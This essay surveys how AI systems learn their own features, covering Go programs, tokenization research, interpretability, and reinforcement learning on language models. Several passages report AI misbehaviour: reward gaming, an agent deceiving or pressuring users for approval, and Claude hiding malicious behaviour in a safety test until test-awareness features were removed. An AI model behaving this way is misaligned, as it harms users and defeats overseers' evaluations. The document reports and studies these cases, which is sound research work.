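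The ownership targets probably help because a game's result contains so little information. A win or loss gives the network only one number from which to learn which of perhaps 200 moves were responsible. Ownership gives it 361 numbers, one for each point on the board, so it can learn that a game was lost in the top left corner. These targets are computed from the finished board, so nobody has to label them, but a person who knew Go had to realise that they would be worth predicting.

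KataGo is a good example of the hybrids that Nielsen thinks often do better than either pure approach. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, whose argument is about the long run. If available computation doubles every two years, waiting about 2.7 years helps as much as the 2.6-fold saving in computation from Wu's knowledge of Go. But someone with 30 graphics processors might not be able to do the project without that saving.

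### Superhuman programs with weak spots

A more worrying result came from Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), who trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacker was weak enough for human amateurs to beat, but it won by leading KataGo into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness.

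KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that repair, a different type of network, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat every repaired program.

A likely explanation is that self-play mostly trains a program on positions that its own copies reach. If neither copy ever aims for a certain type of position, the network gets few examples of it and nothing corrects its mistakes. A program can therefore be strong on average against ordinary opponents and still make large errors. People also have blind spots, but professional players rarely make this kind of mistake about whether a large group is alive, so the programs hadn't learned a concept of "safe group" as general as the human one.

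### Ineffable Intelligence and the choice of a reward

David Silver left DeepMind to apply reinforcement learning far beyond games. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Four of the six added cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described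 Ineffable as having "grand ambitions and no product". Its funding therefore shows investors' confidence in Silver's record, which is mostly in games. A published result from a field without a simulator would be much better evidence that the company's approach works outside games.

The main objection to this plan is that games have two advantages that most of the world lacks. One is a perfect simulator. AlphaZero needed 44 million games of chess. If each trial of a health assistant's advice took a day, 44 million trials would take about 120,000 years, or 120 years with a thousand users at once. MuZero learned its own model for planning, but its main Atari runs took 20 billion frames for each game, which is over ten years of continuous play. A second version, which searched old games again with its latest network, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median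 score of 731%. This shows that the need for experience can fall a long way, but it would have to fall much further where trials are slow or dangerous.

The other advantage is a clear reward, because a Go program only has to win. For a health assistant, somebody has to choose what to reward. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which would combine measurements such as sleep and resting heart rate and use the user's feedback to adjust how much each one counts.

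Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that this leaves the technical problem of the agent's aims unsolved. He expects systems that learn from experience to become very capable, which is why he worries about what they would try to do. An agent that learns to optimise a measurement may do so in ways nobody intended. For instance, a health assistant could lower a user's heart rate by talking them into taking drugs they don't need.

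User feedback would correct such behaviour if the user noticed it and the agent accepted the correction. But an agent whose reward depends on the user's approval can also gain by deceiving or pressuring the user, and a more capable agent would be better at both. Silver and Sutton expect small corrections over time to keep the reward in line with what people want. This seems plausible for an agent weaker than its users, who can see what it is doing and change the reward before it does much harm. Byrnes's objection is about stronger agents. The game programs are no evidence either way, because a Go program that wins by any means the rules allow is doing exactly what its designers wanted.

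## Large language models: representations learned from human text

Language models learn from text that people have already written, which contains both the examples and the right answers. They do not need the perfect simulator and clear reward that made games convenient. They are now the most widely used systems that learn their own features, but researchers disagree about whether they support the case for learned representations, because the text contains so much human knowledge.

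### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the training text and the bar means "given". A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the loss, and a token that it thought unlikely adds a lot. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits.

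Suppose a model reads "The Magic Flute is by Mozart" and gives these invented probabilities to the words that actually come next:

| Next token | Probability | −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| Magic | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| Flute | 1/4 | 2 |
| is | 1/8 | 3 |
| by | 1/32 | 5 |
| Mozart | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 26 bits. The sentence has 28 letters and spaces, each stored as one byte, so the model's loss is 26/28 ≈ 0.93 bits per byte. A second model, with no features that connect operas to composers, might give "Mozart" a probability of only 1/64. The last word then adds 6 bits instead of 1, and the loss rises to 1.11 bits per byte. Gradient descent can close this gap by building a feature for composers. Nobody has to specify this feature, because learning it lowers the loss on many sentences about music.

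The network has too few weights to lower its loss just by memorising the text, so it has to rely mostly on patterns that hold across many sentences. For example, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which is about 350 bytes of text per weight. Any pattern that improves the predictions lowers the loss, whether or not it is the true explanation.

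### Text, filters and tokenizers

The targets come from the text itself, and training determines nearly all the features. People still write the text, choose the objective, design the network and its training procedure, and decide which text to use. For example, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, used a mixture of 85% educational web pages, 10% computer code and 5% mathematics.

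People often choose training text based on a theory about what makes it useful. In *Updates, February 2026*, Raffel (2026) recalls his group's hypothesis that a model trained on web pages is learning many tasks at once, so he wanted a filter to keep only "tasky" pages. His first attempts weren't good enough, and he shelved the project for a while. If a filter like this works, the model benefits from a human idea about learning that isn't in its code.

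The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is the main part of a language model's input that people still design. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. In the text "the then this", "t" + "h" occurs three times, more than any other pair, so "th" becomes a token. "th" + "e" then occurs twice, so "the" becomes a token too, and the text is split as the | the·n | th·i·s. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 continues until it has 128,000 tokens, which average about 4.6 bytes each in English.

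BPE finds its tokens by counting, so nobody writes the list by hand. But people choose the merging rule and the vocabulary size before training begins, and the language model can't revise the result. The model also receives each token as a single number, which doesn't directly show how the token is spelled. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models on CUTE, a test of manipulating words and letters. A token model with 3 billion weights scored 81%, and a byte model of the same size scored 99.9%.

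The obvious alternative is to drop the tokenizer and have the network read bytes. This makes the input four or five times as long, and the network has to do its full computation at every byte, including those that are easy to predict.

### Learning where to cut

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, developed at Meta, groups bytes into "patches" and runs its large network once per patch. Two small networks convert bytes into patches and back. To decide where a patch starts, a separate small language model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, measured as the entropy

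H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

over the 256 possible bytes v. If H is above a threshold, a new patch begins.

If eight letters were equally likely to come first after "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the entropy H would be 3 bits. After "Moz", the letter "a" might have a probability of 0.99 and one other letter 0.01, so H would be only 0.08 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, a patch starts at the "M", and the last letters of "Mozart" don't start new ones. The large network therefore does most of its computation where the next letter is hard to predict.

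With equal training computation, BLT matched Llama 3's performance in models of up to 8 billion weights trained on up to 4 trillion bytes. It could also generate text with up to 50% less computation, but with slightly worse results. However, people still chose the entropy rule and its threshold, and the small model that applies them is trained separately from the main model. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to methods like BLT for this reason and proposes learning where to cut the text by trial and error.

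Hwang and colleagues wanted to train the cuts together with everything else. Their H-Net computes a list of numbers for each byte and compares it with the list for the byte before. The score for a cut is

p = ½ × (1 − similarity)

where the similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the network cuts wherever p is at least 0.5. If two neighbouring bytes have a similarity of 0.8, p is 0.1 and they stay together. At −0.4, p is 0.7 and a new chunk begins.

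A cut is either there or not, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, as with the step function in the XOR network. H-Net gets round this by blending each chunk with the previous one in proportion to its doubt about the cut:

blended chunk = P × new chunk + (1 − P) × previous blended chunk

Here P is the score p at the cut where the chunk begins. Suppose one number in the previous blended chunk is 2 and the number in the same position in the new chunk is 10. With P = 0.6 the result is 6.8, and with P = 0.7 it is 7.6. A small change in P now changes the output, so training can adjust P based on whether the cut helped. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, the chunk lengths fluctuated widely and the predictions got much worse.

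Because an H-Net takes in a sequence and outputs a sequence, one H-Net can sit inside another and group chunks into larger chunks. Hwang and colleagues compared one-level and two-level versions with an ordinary token model and with an H-Net that simply cut at spaces and similar characters. All the models saw the same text and, by the team's count, used about the same computation per byte within each size. Lower is better for bits per byte, and accuracy is the average over seven tests:

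| Model | How it cuts text | Smaller size: bits per byte | Accuracy | Larger size: bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | BPE | 0.756 | 53.3% | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| H-Net | at spaces | 0.755 | 53.4% | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one level | learned | 0.755 | 53.6% | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two levels | learned | 0.743 | 55.5% | 0.715 | 58.2% |

The two-level H-Net did best at both sizes. But one level of learned cuts did no better than the hand-written rule based on spaces, and the network had learned to cut mostly at spaces. So in English, the gain came from the second level rather than from learning the first.

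The way computation was counted may also have favoured H-Net. *Bolmo* (2025), which presents a family of byte models, examines a baseline with the same width and computation per byte as H-Net's smaller token model. It finds that the usual formula overstates the token model's computation by up to about 25%, because it counts looking up a token in a table as a large multiplication. If so, the token model used less computation than the models it was compared with.

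Learned cuts helped more where hand-written rules work poorly. On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-level H-Net reached 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for the token model and 0.748 for the version that cut at spaces. On human DNA, which has no obvious words, ordinary networks needed about 3.6 times as much data as one-level H-Nets to reach the same loss, although the H-Nets had about twice as many weights. On computer code, which is full of spaces, the learned cuts and the space rule tied.

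Researchers have since tried several other ways to do without a fixed tokenizer, with mixed results. Maliyawala and Lisal trained a token model and a byte model with 350 million weights on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The byte model, which used fixed four-byte patches, had a loss 4.9% higher than the token model's on ordinary text and 9.3% higher on code. They trained only one model of each kind. H-Net's team also found that fixed-length chunks did badly, so removing the tokenizer without learning a replacement seems to make models worse.

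Maliyawala and Lisal also show how easily the test setup can change the result of such comparisons. Their token model scored 0.600 bits per byte on code when both models saw the same context, but 0.843 when they tested it on longer stretches than it had trained on, which would have put the byte model ahead.

Wang and colleagues trained byte models without patches. These models had a lower loss than token models with the same number of weights, but always a higher loss than token models that used the same computation. A byte model runs its network more often over the same text, and this extra computation seems to explain most of its advantage. Running each token model's layers four times closed most of the gap.

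Wang and colleagues' byte models still learned something like words. When one copied strings of English words with the spaces removed, its middle layers drew information mainly from a few positions near the ends of words. The researchers then averaged the numbers within each word-like piece and made 7 of the 28 layers work only on the averages, a sequence about a quarter as long. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining, but the same operation badly damaged a token model.

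The best length for a piece seems to depend on the computing budget. In a larger study by Meta, *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 BLT models and found that the best number of bytes per patch differs from BPE's and falls as computation grows. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that the efficiency disadvantage of bytes largely fades at scale for models that predict the next token, but not for models that fill in masked text. Sutton would expect this pattern, in which a human shortcut matters less as computation gets cheaper. But Wang and colleagues found that plain bytes did not catch up at any budget in their range.

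A model may be able to keep the benefits of a tokenizer after the tokenizer is removed. *Bolmo* reports converting trained token models into byte models that match or beat leading token models at 1 and 7 billion weights. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) attempts the same with a 27-billion-weight model and no patches. Most of a converted model's learning still happened with a tokenizer, however. Overall, learned ways of splitting text now compete with hand-designed ones at equal computation, but there is no good evidence yet that they have made English language models improve faster.

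### What the networks represent

A low loss shows that the learned features are useful for prediction, but finding out what they represent takes separate experiments. In the best-known early one, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, that could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When the researchers edited those numbers to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the model was using its representation of the board to make predictions.

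Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, and the legal moves depend on the board. Ordinary text gives researchers no equally well-defined state to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Wes Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, instead looks for any concept that Anthropic's Claude models could put into a word.

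Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the words that the model produces now or later. For a layer's list of numbers h, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. J is a table of slopes, like those in gradient descent, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying h by J estimates what it contributes to the last layer, and the model's own output step converts the result into a score for every token. The averaging matters because it picks out what the numbers usually make the model produce, not just what they do in one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they find this way the J-space.

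In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby".

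Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variation. When they swapped concepts using only that part, the new word reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the remainder. Some of this difference comes from their method, because they found the J-space by looking for effects on words. Stronger evidence for the J-space's importance is that it also affects work the model doesn't put into words. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

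### Good predictions from the wrong features

In other experiments, networks predicted well without learning the underlying laws. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so successfully. They then trained it a little more to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity, but the forces it produced implied a strange law that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

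An orbit is a smooth, repeating curve, so a network can predict the next point from the curve's shape without representing a force. But it is hard to see how a network could reliably predict legal Othello moves without tracking the board. The two results are compatible because training produces whatever features lower the loss most easily, and these match the true structure only when there is no easier way to predict.

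Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture. One evolved on a website as users repeatedly chose the images they liked. The other learned to reproduce that image through gradient descent. In the evolved network, changing a single weight often altered the picture in a sensible way, for instance by opening a skull's mouth. In the trained network, similar changes usually distorted several things at once. Kumar and colleagues call such representations "fractured" when one idea is spread over separate, unconnected parts, and "entangled" when unrelated ideas share the same parts.

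These were small networks for drawing pictures, and nobody has shown that large language models have the same problem to the same degree. The J-space is some evidence that they don't have it everywhere, since many parts of the model use the same representation of a concept. But Kumar's comparison shows that two networks can have identical outputs but very different features, so a good test score is weak evidence that a learned representation will carry over to new problems.

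This is also a problem for people who need to check what a model is doing. Unlike Cyc's rules, a language model's features aren't written by people, so researchers have to find them after training, guess what they mean, and change them to test the guess. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's J-space during a safety test, and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

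But the model can use features that don't appear in the J-space. When a passage called for an adjective, Claude continued it with "unacceptable", yet the lens showed nothing about adjectives unless the researchers had asked for the part of speech. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and the lens's readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens also works best for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. A byte model has no tokens for whole words, so replacing the tokenizer could make this method harder to use.

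### Do language models support the bitter lesson?

Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 podcast, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience.

Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, goes further in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Sutton's essay doesn't mention the knowledge in training data, and Rogers calls this a giant loophole. A Go program can generate its own games, but text exists only if someone wrote it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She thinks scaling has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

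One of Rogers's examples is adjusting the training data until a model does well on chosen benchmarks. Early AI researchers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and Rogers suspects their successors are now collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This works for common patterns, because any large sample of text contains them, but rare ones are still missing, and nobody knows which.

In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view, that language models exemplify the bitter lesson wherever data is plentiful. They compare these models with the translation systems of the 2000s. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed that his system kept improving as he added text, although each equal gain in quality required doubling the amount. Other researchers added grammar and other linguistic structure to their systems, which often helped on small data sets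 but led to no lasting inventions. Google's system remained a table of phrases until neural networks replaced it.

That history also helps separate the value of the text from the value of learned features. By 2007 Google had trained a language model on 2 trillion tokens, which Saphra and colleagues describe as comparable to the training data of modern models. It counted short sequences of words, had no learned features, and could not hold a conversation. Human text in huge quantities was clearly not enough, though learned features can't explain all of the improvement since then, because modern models also use far more computation.

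How much a language model learns depends on the supply of human-written text as well as on computation. According to Limisiewicz and colleagues' fit, the best amount of training text grows roughly as computation to the power 0.475. A hundred times as much computation therefore calls for about nine times as much text (100^0.475 ≈ 8.9), all of which somebody has to have written. Most of that writing was done for other reasons, whereas Cyc's staff had to be paid to write every rule, so text is a very cheap source of knowledge until it runs out.

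People may keep selecting the training text for longer than a strict reading of Sutton would suggest. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, April 2026*, discusses a study that found larger models do better with noisy data than with repeated clean data. Under the study's extrapolation, filtering a web collection of 240 trillion tokens would become harmful for a training run of 10^30 operations. That is 500 million times the largest budget in Limisiewicz's study, and Raffel says he would have interpreted the same result the opposite way. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and it gives no reason to stop filtering now.

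Language models are therefore strong evidence that machines should learn their own features, but much weaker evidence that machines can do without human knowledge. Rogers thinks language models can't do without it, because human knowledge is a large part of what they are supposed to learn. In her 2026 slides, she argues that models can learn a format from model-written text, such as how to lay out a summary, but can't learn new facts from it.

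She is probably right about facts that only people can report, such as what a town's residents think of a new road. Her claim is less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer that no person has written down. AlphaProof's proofs were new content of this kind, and a language model that practises on checkable problems can also learn from its own correct answers.

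## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero: language models that learn from their own attempts

A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, either by comparing them with a known answer or by running code. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses the results of these checks as the reward. A language model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model produces training text that no person had to write.

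### Marking a group of attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version of this method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and each solution gets a reward r. Its advantage A measures how far that reward is above or below the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four solutions and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.0625. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The right solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

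Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the right solution more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A cap limits how much one large change can improve the training objective, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself.

If three of the four solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. It therefore needs questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. The check covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck has the same advantage as one with sound reasoning.

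### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI announced in 2024 that reinforcement learning had made its o1 model much better at mathematics, but it didn't publish the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in Nature, was the first open demonstration. DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict the next token on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually then train such a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek's team skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

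At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through the question set, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right (or the code passed its tests) and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places.

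On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The solutions also got much longer. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

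DeepSeek hadn't written examples of this behaviour for the model to copy, but the starting model's training text probably contained many. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning as finding and improving good solutions among those the starting model can already produce.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, which also trained on a few thousand conversational examples and on other material. The middle column below is for an early version of R1, after it had trained on the conversational examples:

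| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek attributes the early drop in mathematics to the small number of examples. But the final R1 also scored lower than R1-Zero on two of the three reasoning tests. The human-style material mostly made the model easier to use.

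Scores have risen a long way since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, writes in *FrontierMath* that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems designed for top experts. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its 2026 model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch's FrontierMath test. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

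The method works less well where no program can mark the answer. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to mark reasoning tasks, because models learn to exploit the network's mistakes. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-labelled data and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves the tasks

R1-Zero wrote its own solutions, but it still needed questions from outside. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model make up the tasks too. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing:

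- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

Suppose the program sorts a list and removes the smallest number. In deduction, the model gets the list [3, 1, 2] and should answer [2, 3]. In abduction, it gets the output [2, 3] and can answer with any list that produces it, such as [3, 0, 2]. In induction, it has to work out the program from examples.

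When the model proposes a program, a computer runs it to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output every time. Running the program also produces the answer key, so nobody has to write one.

The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a task, it earns 1 − s for proposing that task, except that a task it never solves earns 0. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns 0. This steers the model towards hard tasks that it sometimes solves, which are also the tasks GRPO can learn from.

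Zhao and colleagues started with a coding model that had 7 billion weights. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. The gain in mathematics is more interesting because the model had practised only on programs. Its overall average was slightly higher than those of similar models trained on thousands of questions that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

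"Absolute zero" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from human text and code, and people chose the three task types and the programming language. When a model sets its own tasks, nobody reviews them in advance. In one run, a Llama model inventing a task wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans, which Zhao and colleagues flagged as a safety concern.

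### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

While R1-Zero and Absolute Zero improve at answering questions, SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), trains a model to write material for its own further training. The model reads a passage or a puzzle and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. SEAL trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and then tests it. If the copy does well, SEAL trains the original model to make similar self-edits more likely.

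In one experiment, SEAL's developers tested a model with 1 billion weights on visual puzzles from the ARC collection. They trained it on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each, and then tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. Self-edits written without the reinforcement learning succeeded 20% of the time, and the model solved none of the puzzles without adapting. The test was very small, and the developers had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right training.

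In another experiment, a larger model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage itself, 47.0% after training on SEAL's self-edits, and 46.3% after training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

People wrote the prompt that told SEAL what kind of material to produce. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) let the model write this prompt too. Given a record of its earlier prompts and their scores, the model wrote prompts that came close to the best human-written one but didn't beat it.

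All three systems start from a model that has learned from human text. After that, they divide the work with people as follows:

| | R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | training | training | training |
| Targets | none; checked answers yield a reward | none; running code yields a reward | the model's own text |
| Data | questions from people, solutions from the model | tasks and solutions from the model | passages and puzzles from people, rewritten by the model |
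| Objective | people | people | people |
| Learning procedure | people | people | people, apart from some settings |

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

In the main dispute about this method, critics argue that it only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compare the trained model with its starting point, called the base model, and give both many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

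pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, a model succeeds 5% of the time with one try, 40% with ten and 99.4% with a hundred.

Suppose there are two problems, and the base model has p = 0.05 on both. Training raises p to 0.9 on one and lowers it to 0 on the other. With one try, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With a hundred tries, the trained model averages 50%, the most it can reach, and the base model averages 99.4%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 14 tries.

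Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several families of models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try, but their base models solved more problems when both had many tries. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability comes from its base model and is limited by it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning patterns.

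Some of the base models' successes after many tries may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore used another model to judge the reasoning, and counted only solutions where both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME at every number of tries they tested. But guessing can't explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' answers to hard problems and found sound solutions, and a random guess almost never passes a coding test.

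Another reply is that the trained models needed more training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model failed however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Where it was already strong, often in mathematics, the trained model still lost most of its advantage when both models had many tries.

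The advantage formula helps explain both sides' results. If p = 0.05, a group of 16 solutions contains at least one right answer 56% of the time. This falls to 1.6% if p = 0.001, and in nearly all the remaining cases the model learns nothing. Ordinary training therefore mostly improves the model on problems it already solves occasionally. To learn harder problems, the model needs to train on easier ones first, which raises p on the harder ones until right answers start to appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the problems this way can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

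The clearest test so far is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which used artificial problems and models trained from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning improved results when models had 128 tries at each problem, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. It also helped models apply skills in new settings if pretraining had included at least a few examples of them. So Yue and colleagues seem to be right about typical training in early 2025, but wrong if their claim is that reinforcement learning can never add an ability.

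The difference also matters less in practice than one might expect from the dispute. A base model that finds a certain proof once in a billion tries needs about 700 million tries for an even chance of finding it. Training that raises the chance per try to one in ten gives users a practical way to get the proof, even though the base model could in some sense already produce it.

### When training on one's own output goes wrong

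Training on its own output can also make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models wrote increasingly repetitive nonsense, a decline the researchers call model collapse.

Rare facts are lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the successor can't learn it, and no later model can recover it from its predecessor's text. Each model also adds its own mistakes, which the next one copies.

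But that experiment mostly threw the original text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept it and added each generation's output, and their models didn't collapse. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first if each generation's data replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first if the data accumulates.

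An outside check also keeps a model from learning its own mistakes, because it adds information the model didn't have. R1-Zero's wrong solutions become less likely instead of being copied. R-Zero, a 2025 system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, has no such check. Like Absolute Zero, it invents its own questions, but it treats its most common answer as correct instead of running code. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%.

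Even with a perfect check, a model that finds one good way to solve a problem gets rewarded for repeating it and may stop producing others. Yue and colleagues' result at large k is probably a mild form of the same narrowing, toward correct solutions instead of nonsense.

### Can they find what people didn't know?

The pass@k tests use problems with known answers, so a better test of discovery is whether these models can solve problems that nobody has solved. In an early claim of this kind, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, hadn't known about.

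Bloom later helped to build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). The models worked without internet access, and a separate program confirmed that each proof was valid and proved the intended statement. The score may understate what a model can do, because writing a proof in Lean is extra work.

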